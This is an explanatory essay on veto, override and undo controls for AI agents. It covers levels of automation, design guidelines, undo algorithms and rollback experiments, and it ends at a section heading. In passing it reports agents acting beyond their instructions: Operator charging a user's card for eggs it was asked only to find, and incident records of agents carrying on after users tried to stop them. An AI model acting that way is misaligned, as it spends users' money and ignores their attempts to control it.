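# User override, reversal and authorship in human-centred AI design

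## What are a veto, an override and an undo, and what does authorship mean here?

User override and reversal let a person block or stop an action that an AI system takes for them, or undo it afterwards. These controls matter most for AI agents, which carry out several steps towards a user's goal and change files, accounts or other things outside the conversation. Human-centred AI, a design approach that aims to increase what people can do while keeping them in control of automated systems, requires such controls partly because automated systems make mistakes and partly because of authorship. If a system acts in someone's name and that person could neither refuse the action nor reverse it, it is not obvious that the action is theirs or that they should answer for it.

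Suppose a surveyor asks her AI agent to prepare a report for a client. The agent reads the files in the project folder and renames her draft. It saves a copy of the existing report, then overwrites the original with a new version. It books a courier to take the printed report to the client and emails the client the delivery date. What the surveyor can do about each of these actions depends largely on when she can intervene.

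### Controls before, during and after an action

Before the assistant acts, the surveyor can set limits and veto actions. A limit is a rule she sets in advance for a class of actions. For example, the assistant may spend up to £30, or may write emails but not send them. A veto blocks one proposed action before it takes effect. She can veto the courier booking only if the assistant shows it to her first and then waits.

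Once an action is under way, she can override it. Overriding means replacing the system's decision with one's own or stopping what the system is doing. She might halt the rewriting of the report halfway through, or switch the delivery to a different firm. An override can also be partial. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003), a handbook chapter on how people and machines divide control, describes a "supervisory override" on some aircraft, in which the pilot adds force to the controls when the autopilot's manoeuvre seems unsatisfactory, and the autopilot goes on flying. Inagaki treats this as sharing control, in which person and machine work on the same function at once. In trading control, one hands the function over to the other. The surveyor shares control if she corrects a paragraph while the assistant writes the next, and trades it if she presses stop and finishes the report herself.

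After an action, only undo and compensation remain. Undo restores the previous state, as when the surveyor puts back the saved copy of the report. Compensation is a further action that makes up for an effect nobody can reverse exactly. If the delivery date in the email was wrong, she can send a correction, but the client has still read the first message. An action is irreversible when undo and compensation are both either impossible or too burdensome.

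These periods vary in length between actions. Sending an email takes an instant, so a control that works only during the action is of very little use. A courier booking stays open for hours before the van arrives.

A veto and an undo also depend on different things. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, a 2026 paper on designing agents for regulated settings, says that the designer decides whether a human must approve an action, whereas whether it can be undone is a property of the action, determined by what the software tool does and how practical a rollback is. The surveyor can approve the email with full attention and still be unable to recall it, but if the assistant renames her draft without asking, she can change the name back in seconds. Reversibility can also depend on preparation. In this example, the overwritten report can be restored only because the assistant saved a copy first.

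Reported failures divide along similar lines. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classified 695 publicly documented incidents. They distinguish four situations: the user has no easy way to pause or constrain the agent, the user sees the problem but has no time to stop it, the user tries to stop the agent but it carries on, and nobody can repair the result. They separated lack of time from the failed stop while revising their categories, because the incidents differed in what the user could have done. The incidents come from two public databases, so they can't be used to estimate how common each failure is, but they do give a reason not to treat "control" as one thing that a user either has or lacks.

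### The ten levels of automation

Engineers were grading the division of work between people and computers long before AI agents existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms, and proposed a ten-level scale. Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* presents the levels as a reply to the notion, common at the time, that a system is either automated or not. The table paraphrases the simplified version that Sheridan published in 1992, which Inagaki reproduces, and adds courier examples for illustration.

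| Level | What the computer does | The courier booking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The surveyor finds and books a courier herself |
| 2 | Sets out all the options | The assistant lists every courier available |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It lists three |
| 4 | Suggests one | It recommends one, and she makes the booking |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It books when she clicks "approve" |
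| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a set time | It books after ten minutes unless she blocks it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It books and sends her a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | It books, and she finds out if she asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | It books, and its own rules determine whether she hears of it |
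| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | It books, and nothing she enters has any effect |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for the veto. The surveyor can prevent the booking at both levels, but at level 6 she has to act to do so. If she is in a meeting and sees no messages, a level 5 assistant books nothing, while a level 6 assistant books the courier when the ten minutes are up. Her veto at level 6 therefore depends on her noticing the proposal and thinking about it in time.

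The International Committee for Robot Arms Control's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* call this arrangement unacceptable for weapons, because a short time to veto leaves no room for doubt and reinforces automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer and not look for evidence against it. The guidelines also cite an experiment by Cummings on an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight, in which operators' accuracy dropped significantly when the computer's recommendations were wrong. They cite it against a different form of control, so applying it to short veto windows is an inference. That inference is reasonable for a targeting decision made in seconds, but weaker for a courier and a ten-minute window.

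Above level 6 the person cannot prevent the action, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what she learns afterwards. The scale also does not account for undo. It puts a booking that the surveyor can cancel for free at the same level as one she cannot cancel at all, though her position is very different.

One system can have several levels of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed in 2000 that designers choose a level separately for gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. The surveyor's assistant might read the files entirely by itself but still need her approval to spend money. Inagaki gives the example of the collision-avoidance system on airliners, which he puts at level 4. It can select a manoeuvre automatically and tell the pilots to climb, but it cannot move the aircraft, and pilots may disregard the advice when they are sure it is wrong.

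Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, makes a more basic objection, that a single line from human control to full automation implies that more of one must mean less of the other. He proposes two separate axes and argues that designers should often aim high on both. (Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than he expected, and his book adds that he and Verplank never meant them as guidance for design.) The surveyor's case lends Shneiderman some support, because her assistant could do all the work and still offer a preview, a stop button and a saved copy. But previews take time and attention to read, and if she had to check every step there would be little point in delegating, so some of the trade-off between control and automation remains.

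### The user's role, from operator to observer

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade agents by the role that remains for the user, whereas the 1978 scale grades what the computer does. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without the user's involvement. In practice, this means how much the agent completes before the user is involved again. They name five user roles, each with its own controls.

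As an *operator*, the surveyor plans the work herself and calls on the assistant for help. It may suggest a courier, but it books nothing until she approves. As a *collaborator*, she and the assistant plan the work together and divide the steps, and she can edit its work or take over at any time. As a *consultant*, she advises while the assistant leads. She can pause it, comment, and have it change or repeat earlier steps, but she may be unable to take control or edit the text directly. As an *approver*, she hears from the assistant only when it is stuck, lacks a password or similar credential, or needs her to approve a consequential action. She can specify beforehand which actions need approval. As an *observer*, she can read a log of its activity, and her only control is an emergency switch that shuts everything off.

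The labels in the earlier autonomy scale by Morris and colleagues (2023) describe the AI's role. The "consultant" in their second level, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces it, is an AI that a human calls on. For Feng and colleagues, the consultant is the human, and the agent is in charge of the work.

Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. An assistant that can book couriers can still ask first every time. Their levels are a conceptual proposal, without an experiment on how users fare at each. The approver level requires an agent to tell reliably which actions are consequential, and they leave open how it can do this. If the assistant classes the email as consequential and the booking as routine, the surveyor can veto the email but not the booking. Feng and colleagues also ask how to keep approvers from rubber-stamping. A surveyor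 who clicks "approve" on every prompt without reading it is an approver by design but not much more than an observer in practice. Wang and colleagues allowed for this kind of gap by coding each incident according to the role people actually held when the failure occurred.

### Three questions about authorship

Neither scale determines whose action the result is. Here, a person is the author of an action when it carries out that person's decision. Wang and colleagues include the case of a journalist who asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs nearby. Operator bought a dozen for about $31 and charged them to his card. He had decided only to look for eggs, so he was not the author of the purchase, even though it was made in his name.

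Someone who asks "Was it hers?" about the surveyor could mean at least three things. The first is whether she had a sense of agency, the experience of causing an event through her own action. This may be an immediate feeling or a later judgement, and psychologists measure the two in different ways. The second is whether she was responsible, so that she can properly be praised or blamed for the outcome. Legal liability is separate, since the law can require someone to pay for damage that nobody blames them for. The third is whether she was the author of a work, the person who made a text, image or program. Here again, her own feeling, other people's opinion and the legal definition may differ.

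A person's sense of having done something may not match her responsibility for it. Suppose the ten-minute window for blocking the courier booking runs out while the surveyor is in her meeting. She does not feel that she booked anything, but she chose that setting and had the power to stop the booking, so there is a fair case for holding her responsible if the fare is wasted. Now suppose she reads the email, clicks "send" and feels that she sent it, but the delivery date is wrong because the assistant misread a confirmation she never saw. It would be harsh to blame her for that error.

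The report raises the question of who authored a work. If the assistant composed nearly all of the new version and the surveyor signed it, she answers to the client for its errors, though a colleague might well deny that she wrote it. The incidents that Wang and colleagues collected include a similar case on a larger scale, a Deloitte report priced at A$440,000 whose fabricated research and quotations were discovered only after publication. The firm had to answer for that report whether or not anyone there had written the false passages. Conversely, if the assistant only put the surveyor's draft in order and then sent it without her consent, she would be the author of the text but not of the decision to send it.

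Shneiderman links human control to mastery, creativity and responsibility, and many designers share his view. The claim examined here is the negative side of that view, that removing the veto, the override and the undo weakens a person's authorship and responsibility. People without these controls would have less sense of having acted, would be less properly answerable for what happened, and would have a weaker claim to authorship of any resulting work. Each of these three claims could be true even if the other two were false.

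## What do the design principles require, and what reasons do they give?

Designers asked for ways to stop and reverse a computer's actions long before computers acted on anyone's behalf. In the early 1970s, Warren Teitelman built a "programmer's assistant" for the Lisp programming system that became Interlisp. It kept a history of the programmer's commands, and an UNDO command reversed their effects. Programmers used it mostly to reverse their own mistakes. The principles for AI systems come largely from those for ordinary software, even though the user of an AI agent may want to reverse something she neither did nor expected.

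### From reversible commands to guidelines for AI

*Interface Style and Eclecticism* recounts that Shneiderman introduced the term "direct manipulation" in 1983 for a then-new class of systems. These systems display the objects a person works with, and the user points at them or drags them instead of typing commands. The user's actions are quick, small and reversible, and their effects are visible at once. In an example Shneiderman gave in 2021, a file drops into the trash can with a clinking sound. If it was the wrong file, the user knows where it went and can drag it out again.

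His textbook *Designing the User Interface*, first published in 1986, lists "golden rules" for design. One is to permit easy reversal of actions, because people who know they can undo an error are less anxious and more willing to try unfamiliar options. Another is to keep users in charge, so that they initiate actions rather than merely respond to the system. An AI agent could follow the rule on reversal and still break the rule on initiative. For example, if the surveyor's assistant makes only changes she can undo but prompts her every few minutes, she spends the day responding to it.

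In *Improving a Human-Computer Dialogue* (1990), Rolf Molich and Jakob Nielsen advise designers to "provide clearly marked exits". An exit, such as a cancel button, lets a person leave a situation she did not mean to enter, but it does not necessarily reverse what happened before she left. Nielsen later broadened the rule into "user control and freedom", which also covers undo and redo. Cohoon (2026), a user experience researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, uses the 1990 rule to argue for stop buttons on AI agents and for version control, which keeps earlier copies of the code the agents write.

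The most detailed of these sets of principles comes from Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*. The team, most of whom worked at Microsoft, collected 168 recommendations from industry, the press and academic papers, and reduced them to 18 guidelines. Three of these bear directly on user control:

- *Support efficient dismissal.* People should find it easy to dismiss or ignore an AI service that they do not want. The surveyor can close a suggested courier without answering it.
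- *Support efficient correction.* They should find it easy to edit, refine or recover when the system is wrong. She can change a wrong delivery date in the assistant's draft.
- *Provide global controls.* They should be able to set what the system monitors and how it behaves in general. She can specify that the assistant never emails clients.

None of the 18 guidelines is specifically about stopping an action already under way. An early draft included one on telling users when to take control, but the team found few examples of it in the products they inspected and merged it into a guideline on doing less when the system is uncertain. This is understandable, because those products mostly recommended, sorted or searched for things. Users have more occasions to stop an agent that works through a long task.

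Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* are advice. Microsoft tells product teams on the guidelines' web page to work out which ones to prioritise. A team can therefore follow this process and still release a product without an undo.

### Four reasons for giving people control

Designers give several reasons for these controls and often conflate them. The reasons support different controls, and some apply regardless of how well the AI performs.

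One reason is that users need to be able to recover from errors. Amershi and colleagues point out that AI systems draw conclusions under uncertainty, which makes errors common and hard to prevent. Designers should at least make the errors they cannot prevent easy to correct. This reason weakens as a system becomes more accurate, although a rare error may still be serious enough to justify an undo function.

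Undo gives users freedom to explore even when the assistant makes no errors. The surveyor might ask for her report in three different arrangements, look at each, and then need a way back to her own. A veto is less useful here, because she cannot judge an arrangement until she has seen it. A more capable assistant could make undo more valuable, since it would give her more alternatives worth trying.

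The need for predictability is a stronger reason to provide limits and previews than to provide undo. Shneiderman argues in a 2021 essay that people who depend on automation must be able to anticipate what it will do. If the assistant unexpectedly rewrites the surveyor's conclusions, she can restore them, but doing so does not help her predict the next unexpected change. AI makes predictability harder to achieve because, as Amershi and colleagues note, the same input may produce a different response after an update or for a different user.

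Shneiderman argues that people need to anticipate what their tools will do because people, not machines, are responsible for the outcome. Cohoon also assumes that humans remain accountable. Shneiderman's argument starts from responsibility and concludes that people need control. Arguing in the opposite direction, that someone without control is less properly answerable, requires the further premise that nobody should have to answer for what they could not influence. A designer can therefore accept Shneiderman's argument and add an undo button without deciding who is to blame when a product lacks one.

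### The 1997 debate over delegation

All four reasons are easier to satisfy when the user performs each action herself, which raises the question of whether she should delegate at all. Shneiderman and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated this at two user interface conferences in 1997, arguing over direct manipulation versus intelligent agents, and published excerpts (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997).

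Shneiderman argued for direct manipulation. The organisers of CHI 97 (1997) summarised his case in a press release: agents work autonomously, but most people want control and a sense of accomplishment, and direct manipulation is the best way to provide them. For example, a person who arranges her own photographs gets both an album and the accomplishment of having made it, whereas an agent could give her only the album.

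Maes argued for software that, in a phrase Shneiderman later quoted, "can take initiative because it knows what your interests are." She had explained why in a 1994 article, *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload*. Under direct manipulation, users must start every task and monitor every event themselves, which she thought would become impractical as more untrained people used computers for more tasks. Her proposal left users some control. One of her agents learned to handle email by watching its user, who set two confidence thresholds. The agent acted when its confidence was above the higher threshold and only made a suggestion when it was between the two.

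Maes and Shneiderman each have the better case for some tasks. Maes is right about monitoring, because even an excellent display of courier prices is no use to a surveyor who is asleep when the price drops. Shneiderman's objection is more persuasive when it is unclear what the user wants. An agent that "knows what your interests are" may be wrong about them, as the journalist discovered when Operator bought the eggs he had only asked it to find.

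Shneiderman predicted in 2021 that future technologies would more likely resemble powerful tools and appliances than teammates or partners. In 2026, Cohoon described users stating the result they want and AI tools choosing the approach and making assumptions about the goal, which is closer to Maes's view than to Shneiderman's. Cohoon still applies the older usability principles to these tools, so the demand for control has persisted even as delegation has spread.

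### Control and automation as separate dimensions

Shneiderman's 2020 framework puts control and automation on separate axes, but it does not require a high level of both in every case. For example, an airbag has to act before anyone could intervene, and people who play the piano want to do it themselves.

He illustrates the axes with four devices that give hospital patients pain relief. A simple drip delivers a fixed amount, with little automation and little control. A more automated device sets the dose from the time of day and body sensor readings, but it does not measure how much pain the patient feels. A third device has a trigger that the patient squeezes for more medicine, with a lockout of 6 to 10 minutes and a limit on the total over one to four hours. In the design he favours, the patient still squeezes a trigger, but sensors and machine learning choose the dose, and staff in a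 control centre monitor hundreds of devices.

That last design is probably safer, and it responds to pain that no sensor can detect. With the simple trigger, the patient determined the dose within fixed limits, but now software determines it. Shneiderman rates the design high on both human control and automation, yet for dose size, automation has increased at the expense of the patient's control.

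The framework also recognises that a design can have too much automation or too much human control. Shneiderman's main example of excessive automation is MCAS, an automatic flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX. He writes that its designers believed it could not fail, so the manual did not describe it and pilots were not trained to switch to manual override. An override is of little use to pilots who do not know the system exists. Excessive human control lets people make deadly mistakes, so on this account human-centred design sometimes refuses what the user asks for. Shneiderman's examples are cars that will not start if the driver's breath contains too much alcohol, and airliners that prevent pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a landing-gear sensor shows that the plane is on the ground.

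To reach high levels of both, Shneiderman proposes what he calls the Prometheus Principles, after the figure in Greek myth who gave people fire:

- consistent interfaces in which users can form, express and revise their intent
- a continuous visual display of the objects and actions that concern them
- rapid, incremental and reversible actions
- informative feedback on each action by the user
- progress indicators
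- reports that confirm completion

Much of this extends direct manipulation to automated systems. A lift meets several of the principles: a button lights up to acknowledge the request, a display shows the current floor, and a tone marks the arrival. The list includes reversibility but not a veto. The principles seem to assume that the user starts each action, in which case she has little need to block one.

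An agent that works for hours does not fit that assumption. Suppose the surveyor's assistant spends an afternoon rewriting the report and makes several hundred choices about wording, order and which measurements to include. The surveyor has no control over these choices at least until she reviews the result, and checking every one would defeat the purpose of delegating. For any single choice, more automation seems to mean less control, as on the old one-dimensional scale.

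The best reply is that control depends more on which decisions a person keeps than on how many. Lift passengers choose the floor and let software coordinate the cars, and few would say they had lost control of the journey. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026) applies a similar division to social surveys. Workshop participants wanted human researchers to decide a survey's purpose and initial questions, and how to weight and interpret the answers. An AI interviewer could adjust the wording, ask follow-up questions and do a first pass over the responses. On this view, the surveyor remains in control if she decides what the report is for, what it must include and when it goes to the client.

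I find this convincing only where someone can tell the important decisions from the minor ones in advance.

In the survey example, rewording a question looks minor, but *When Does AI Augment Work?* also warns that the AI interviewer becomes part of the measuring instrument and may introduce hidden assumptions this way. The surveyor's assistant could do something similar by leaving out one damp reading to shorten a paragraph. Lifts avoid the problem because their setting is standardised. Shneiderman himself places complex, poorly understood tasks at the research frontier and calls for objective measures of control and autonomy. Until these exist, it is hard to check whether an agent is high on both axes. His framework gives designers good reason to try to improve both, but it does not show that they can do so for every task.

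### The principle as a design pattern

Microsoft's *Pattern 9C*, "Undo automated actions", explains how to apply the guideline on efficient correction. It covers cases where an AI system changes a user's input unprompted and might be wrong. The designer has to tell the user that the system made a change and give her a way to reverse it.

Suppose the surveyor types a client's name, "Thorne", and her assistant changes it to "Thorn". Under this pattern, a short notice appears beside the name with a button that restores her spelling. The notice alerts her to the button, which she might otherwise never look for, and the button saves her from having to find and retype the name herself. She also learns something from the notice about how reliable the assistant is with names.

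Microsoft lists several ways that user correction can go wrong. Users may not realise that they can correct the system, may not see how, or may be unsure which output their correction applies to. This last problem is likely to be worse with agents. A notice beside one word clearly refers to that word, but an "undo" button at the end of an afternoon's work could refer to the last sentence or to the entire report. In some settings, such as driving, making a correction is itself dangerous or disruptive.

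Even a well-designed undo takes effort each time someone uses it. Microsoft warns that repeated correction can be more work for users than doing the task themselves, and suggests letting them turn the feature off. One of Cohoon's interviewees similarly felt that it might be easier to do the work directly than to keep reviewing and revising with AI tools. An undo limits the damage from a single error, but frequent errors need a different setting or a better system.

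### What the tests of the guidelines measured

Amershi and colleagues describe their guidelines as validated, meaning that people checked them against existing products. First, 11 team members tried the draft guidelines on 13 products or features. The team then recruited 49 practitioners in human-computer interaction, mainly through mailing lists at a large software company. The practitioners examined 20 popular products, two from each of ten categories such as email, navigation, web search and voice assistants. Each practitioner took one AI feature of a product they knew and looked for examples of every guideline. They rated each example on a five-point scale from "clearly violated" to "clearly applied", and rated how clear the guidelines were.

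After removing duplicates and misunderstandings, the team had 785 responses. The product followed the guideline in 313 of them, broke it in 277, and fell in between in 89. In the other 106, the practitioner judged that the guideline did not apply. Products often failed to follow some guidelines that seemed relevant, including the one on global controls. Eleven more experts compared the old and new wording of nine revised guidelines and preferred the new wording for eight.

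These results show that practitioners could understand the guidelines and recognise them in a range of products. They do not show that following the guidelines improves outcomes. The study counted both applications and violations of a guideline as evidence that it was relevant. For example, the team recorded a violation when one practitioner found no way to customise an autocomplete feature, but nobody measured whether people who could customise such a feature wrote faster, made fewer mistakes or preferred the product.

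Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023) addressed that question more directly in *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*. Two of them had also co-written the original guidelines. They ran a separate survey for each of the 18 guidelines, in which participants read short descriptions of two fictional products, one that followed the guideline and one that broke it. Participants rated both products and chose between them. The surveys also varied the AI's performance, so some participants read that the product worked well "most of the time" and others that it only "sometimes" did. Two surveys failed because participants did not notice the intended difference. The analysis of the other 16 included 1,043 people.

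The table gives results for the guidelines closest to user control and for the one on invocation, which concerns starting an AI service on request. The effect size is roughly the share of variation in ratings that following the guideline explains. Li and colleagues call an effect small from 0.02, medium from 0.13 and large from 0.26.

| Guideline | What the better product offered | Participants who preferred it | Effect on feeling in control |
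|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient invocation | A button to request slide layouts | 58 of 60 | 0.21 |
| Efficient dismissal | A button to dismiss suggested layouts | 56 of 61 | 0.23 |
| Efficient correction | The ability to edit a layout after choosing it | 56 of 60 | 0.32 |
| Global controls | A setting to mark email contacts as important | 58 of 65 | 0.10 |

Li and colleagues caution against comparing the guidelines because each survey was independent, but the preference within each survey is clear. Another of their results gives Shneiderman's framework some support. On average, participants felt more in control with an email program that held back notifications when it sensed that the user was busy, even though the software made the decision. However, five of the 68 participants preferred the other program because they wanted that control themselves.

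This evidence shows what people expect from a product they have read about. The participants did not lose work to a bad layout or spend a week dismissing suggestions, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that reading a scenario is not an exact substitute for using a product over time. Each guideline also had only one scenario, about office software with moderate stakes. Experiments with working systems can show whether the preference lasts and whether results improve.

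If people value correction mainly as a way to recover from errors, it should matter more to them when the AI performs worse. In their surveys, Li and colleagues found no significant sign of this for dismissal, correction or global controls. *Measuring User Experience Inclusivity in Human-AI Interaction via Five User Problem-Solving Styles* (2021), which draws on the same experiments, reports a substantial effect only for the guideline on learning from user behaviour. The test was weak, since even the better-performing product "sometimes made mistakes" and the two descriptions differed by only a few words. The participants' comments also suggest another explanation. Some wanted to edit the layout because the software would make mistakes, while others wanted to arrange the slide to suit themselves, which they would still want if the software made no mistakes.

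## How does undo work, and which actions cannot be undone?

Most editors record the user's edits on two stacks, which are lists where the last item added is the first removed. Each new edit goes onto the undo stack. When the user presses undo, the editor takes the latest edit off that stack, restores what was there before, and puts the edit on the redo stack so that it can be redone. The user's next new edit empties the redo stack. Otherwise, as Stewen and Kleppmann explain in *Undo and Redo Support for Replicated Registers* (2024), the history would branch and redo would no longer have a single next step.

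Two stacks are enough for one person who notices a mistake straight away. They suit an AI agent less well, because the surveyor may find the agent's mistake hours later, after both of them have made more changes to the same files.

### Undoing one step out of many

Suppose the assistant deletes a paragraph about damp, and the surveyor makes twenty more edits before she notices. With an ordinary undo stack, she would have to reverse all twenty to get the paragraph back. Selective undo reverses one chosen step and leaves the later ones in place. *Baseline* (2025), a paper on versioning data, defines the right result as what would exist if the chosen step had never happened but all the later steps had.

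Software cannot always produce that result by deleting the step from the history, because later steps may depend on it. If the assistant adds a paragraph and the surveyor corrects a sentence in it, removing the paragraph also removes her correction.

*A Constraint-based Approach for Generating Transformation Patterns* (2015) describes two undo methods for shared editors and where they fail. One method moves the unwanted step to the end of the history by swapping it with each later step, then reverses it. This fails when two steps cannot be swapped, as with the new paragraph and the correction inside it. The other method undoes steps from the newest backwards, which takes many operations and stops at any step that has no inverse. A more limited option is region undo, which *Just Undo It* (2024) credits to Prakash and Knister. It reverses changes in one part of a document, so the surveyor could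 restore her conclusions without changing the rest of the report.

### Undo in shared documents

When several people edit a document, an undo button could reverse the latest change by anyone (global undo) or the latest change by the person who presses it (local undo). Stewen and Kleppmann tested Google Sheets, Google Slides, Excel Online, PowerPoint Online, Figma and Miro. None of the six uses global undo, probably because a user might reverse a colleague's work on a page she could not see.

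Local undo can still remove a colleague's work. Suppose the surveyor enters "Tuesday" in an empty cell of a shared spreadsheet, a colleague changes it to "Wednesday", and the surveyor presses undo. In five of the products, undo restores whatever was there before the surveyor's own last change, so the cell becomes empty and "Wednesday" is lost. Miro instead blocks her undo once the colleague has changed the same item. Under the definition in *Baseline*, undo should do nothing here, because the cell would contain "Wednesday" even if the surveyor had typed nothing.

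Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested what happens when the unwanted change is an agent's. They made small text files, applied an agent's edit, and in some cases added a later edit by someone else. They then tried three ways of removing the agent's edit:

- Restoring a saved copy of the whole file erased the later edit in all eight cases that had one.
- A guard that restores the copy only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did refused in all eight. The later edit survived, but so did the agent's mistake.
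- A three-way merge compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file. It removed the agent's edit and kept the later one in the four cases where they were in separate paragraphs. In the four where both edits were on the same line, it left the file alone.

The surveyor's saved copy of her report therefore protects her only until someone edits the new version. After that, she has to either choose which changes to lose or merge the two versions by hand.

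Undo commands can reverse the wrong person's work. In one test, an agent saved a change in Git, a version-control system, and a colleague then saved another. A command to go back one step removed the colleague's change from the current history and left the agent's. In another test, deleting a database table that the agent had created also deleted a row someone had since added to it. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a test that checked only for that match would have passed. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that a test of undo should check both that the mistake is gone and that later work is still there. Their cases are few and deliberately chosen, so they show that these losses can happen but not how common they are.

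### Compensation and sagas

Databases have a stronger form of undo for work in progress. A transaction is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. The database can roll back the whole group only before it commits the transaction, which makes the changes permanent. Waghmare and Sufi demonstrated this limit with a database tool for agents that commits each update before it reports back. When they issued a rollback command afterwards, there was no open transaction to reverse.

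A transaction kept open for hours can still be rolled back, but it could also hold up everyone else who needs the same records. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed an alternative called a saga, which divides a long transaction into short ones that commit immediately and pairs each with a compensating transaction. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. For example, a system that has created a folder and put a file in it should remove the file before the folder.

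Developers have since adapted sagas to AI agents. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes SagaLLM, a system that writes the compensating actions while it plans the work.

If the assistant books a courier and then cancels, the surveyor may still owe a fee, and the courier firm may already have turned away another customer. Someone has to decide whether these remaining effects are acceptable, and designers can build that decision into the software only if they know which effects the user will tolerate.

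### Four classes of action

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, apply these ideas to agents whose users change their minds halfway through a task. They sort actions into four classes by their effect on the world outside the agent:

- *No change.* The action leaves the world as it was, like reading a file. (They call this class "idempotent", a word that usually covers any action with the same effect whether one does it once or twice.)
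- *Reversible.* An exact undo exists, such as deleting a file the agent has just created.
- *Compensable.* Only compensation is possible. Their examples are correcting a sent email and cancelling a ticket for a fee.
- *Irreversible.* Even compensation is impossible or too costly. Deleting the only copy of some data belongs here, as does a payment that has settled.

They treat the agent's working context separately. This context is the agent's record of the conversation and its observations, and software can always cut it back to an earlier point, whatever has happened outside the record.

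From the classes they define a *reversibility ratio* for a task. It is the number of tools in the no-change and reversible classes, divided by the number of tools available. Suppose the surveyor's assistant has exactly five tools and uses each once:

1. It reads the project files, which changes nothing.
2. It renames her draft, which it can reverse.
3. It overwrites the report after saving a copy, which it can also reverse.
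4. It books a courier for Tuesday, which it can compensate for by cancelling.
5. It emails the client the delivery date, which it can compensate for with a correction.

Three of the five tools either change nothing or can be reversed exactly, so the ratio is 0.6. Zhai and colleagues infer from this ratio that at least 40% of an agent's steps should on average carry an unavoidable cost if the user changes her mind. That does not follow, because the ratio ignores how often the agent uses each tool. An assistant that reads fifty files and books one courier has far fewer such steps than one that sends fifty emails, even if both have the same five tools. A compensable step also needs no compensation if the new request does not conflict with it.

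Their broader claim is that an agent's flexibility is "bounded by its reversibility". The proof is short and follows from the definitions. If no action can make up for an effect, a better planner cannot find one. The claim is useful in practice because it directs attention to the tools. A courier firm could offer free cancellation, or a designer could have the assistant send the email last.

### The earliest-conflict rule

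After step five, the surveyor asks for delivery on Wednesday instead of Tuesday. The assistant could restart the job, but that would waste the reading and rewriting, which the new date does not affect. Zhai and colleagues propose that the agent check its steps in order to find the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, then return to the point just before that action and plan the rest again.

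Here the earliest conflict is the courier booking at step four. The assistant returns to the state after step three, keeping the renamed draft and the new report. It cancels Tuesday's courier, books one for Wednesday and sends the client a correction.

Zhai and colleagues prove that returning to this point minimises both the cost of compensation and the amount of wasted work if three assumptions hold. First, if all the compensable and irreversible actions an agent keeps are consistent with the new request, so are the other steps it keeps. Second and third, going back further never reduces the cost of compensation or the amount of wasted work. Under the first assumption, the agent must return to some point before the courier booking, and doing so is enough to make the remaining steps consistent. Under the other two, going back further than step three cannot reduce either quantity.

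The first assumption is the easiest to break. If the assistant had printed "Delivered Tuesday" on the cover of the new report, the report would now be wrong too. The rule would not catch this error, because it checks only compensable and irreversible actions, and overwriting the report is reversible. Zhai and colleagues call the assumption a reasonable approximation.

The proof also compares only rollbacks to a single point. Suppose the assistant had ordered office stationery between the booking and the email. The rule would cancel that order along with everything else after step three, even though the new delivery date doesn't affect it. A selective undo would leave the order in place. Another problem is that the published algorithm reverses the discarded steps from earliest to latest, whereas a saga would start with the latest. In the folder and file example, the algorithm would try to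 remove the folder first.

### Testing the rule on StreamBench

Zhai and colleagues tested the rule on StreamBench, a set of three simulated jobs of 12 to 15 steps: planning an event, arranging travel, and writing and publishing a report. They varied the reversibility ratio from 1.0 to 0.25 by changing which tools were available. In the main experiment, the user changed the request immediately after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action, always in a way that contradicted that action. For example, the agent had just sent a proposal for an indoor dinner when the user asked for an outdoor barbecue. A language model scored the results from 1 to 5.

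The experiment had 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, divided equally among seven ways of responding to the change. The table gives averages for five of them. A wasted step is one that the agent completed before the change and then discarded.

| Response to the change | Quality | Wasted steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the final request from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 18.0 |
| Returns to just before the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 27.6 |
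| Compensates for everything and restarts | 3.17 | 11.41 | 30.2 |
| Carries on with the new request, reversing nothing | 2.78 | 0 | 28.2 |
| Ignores the change | 1.99 | 0 | 22.9 |

A full restart wasted 14.6 times as many steps as the earliest-conflict rule, with no statistically clear difference in quality. The ratio was this large partly because the first compensable action in each job came at step nine, after eight steps that were free or easy to reverse, so the rule usually discarded one step while a restart discarded all of them. The advantage shrank when Zhai and colleagues varied the timing in a simulation without a real language model. For changes that arrived after every compensable and irreversible action, the rule wasted 2.10 steps and a restart wasted 7.67, about 3.7 times as many. In the surveyor's example, the rule discards two steps and a restart discards five.

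Total steps also fell by much less, from 30.2 to 27.6. The quality result did not hold for every model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, in 60 runs per method, returning to the earliest conflict scored 2.07, a full restart 2.48 and ignoring the user 2.08. Zhai and colleagues say the rule had weaker results on smaller models because these models replan poorly after a rollback. An agent may therefore reverse the right steps and still do the remaining work badly. All the tools were simulated, so the experiment did not test cancellations with real courier firms, which might refuse them.

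### Is a sent email compensable or irreversible?

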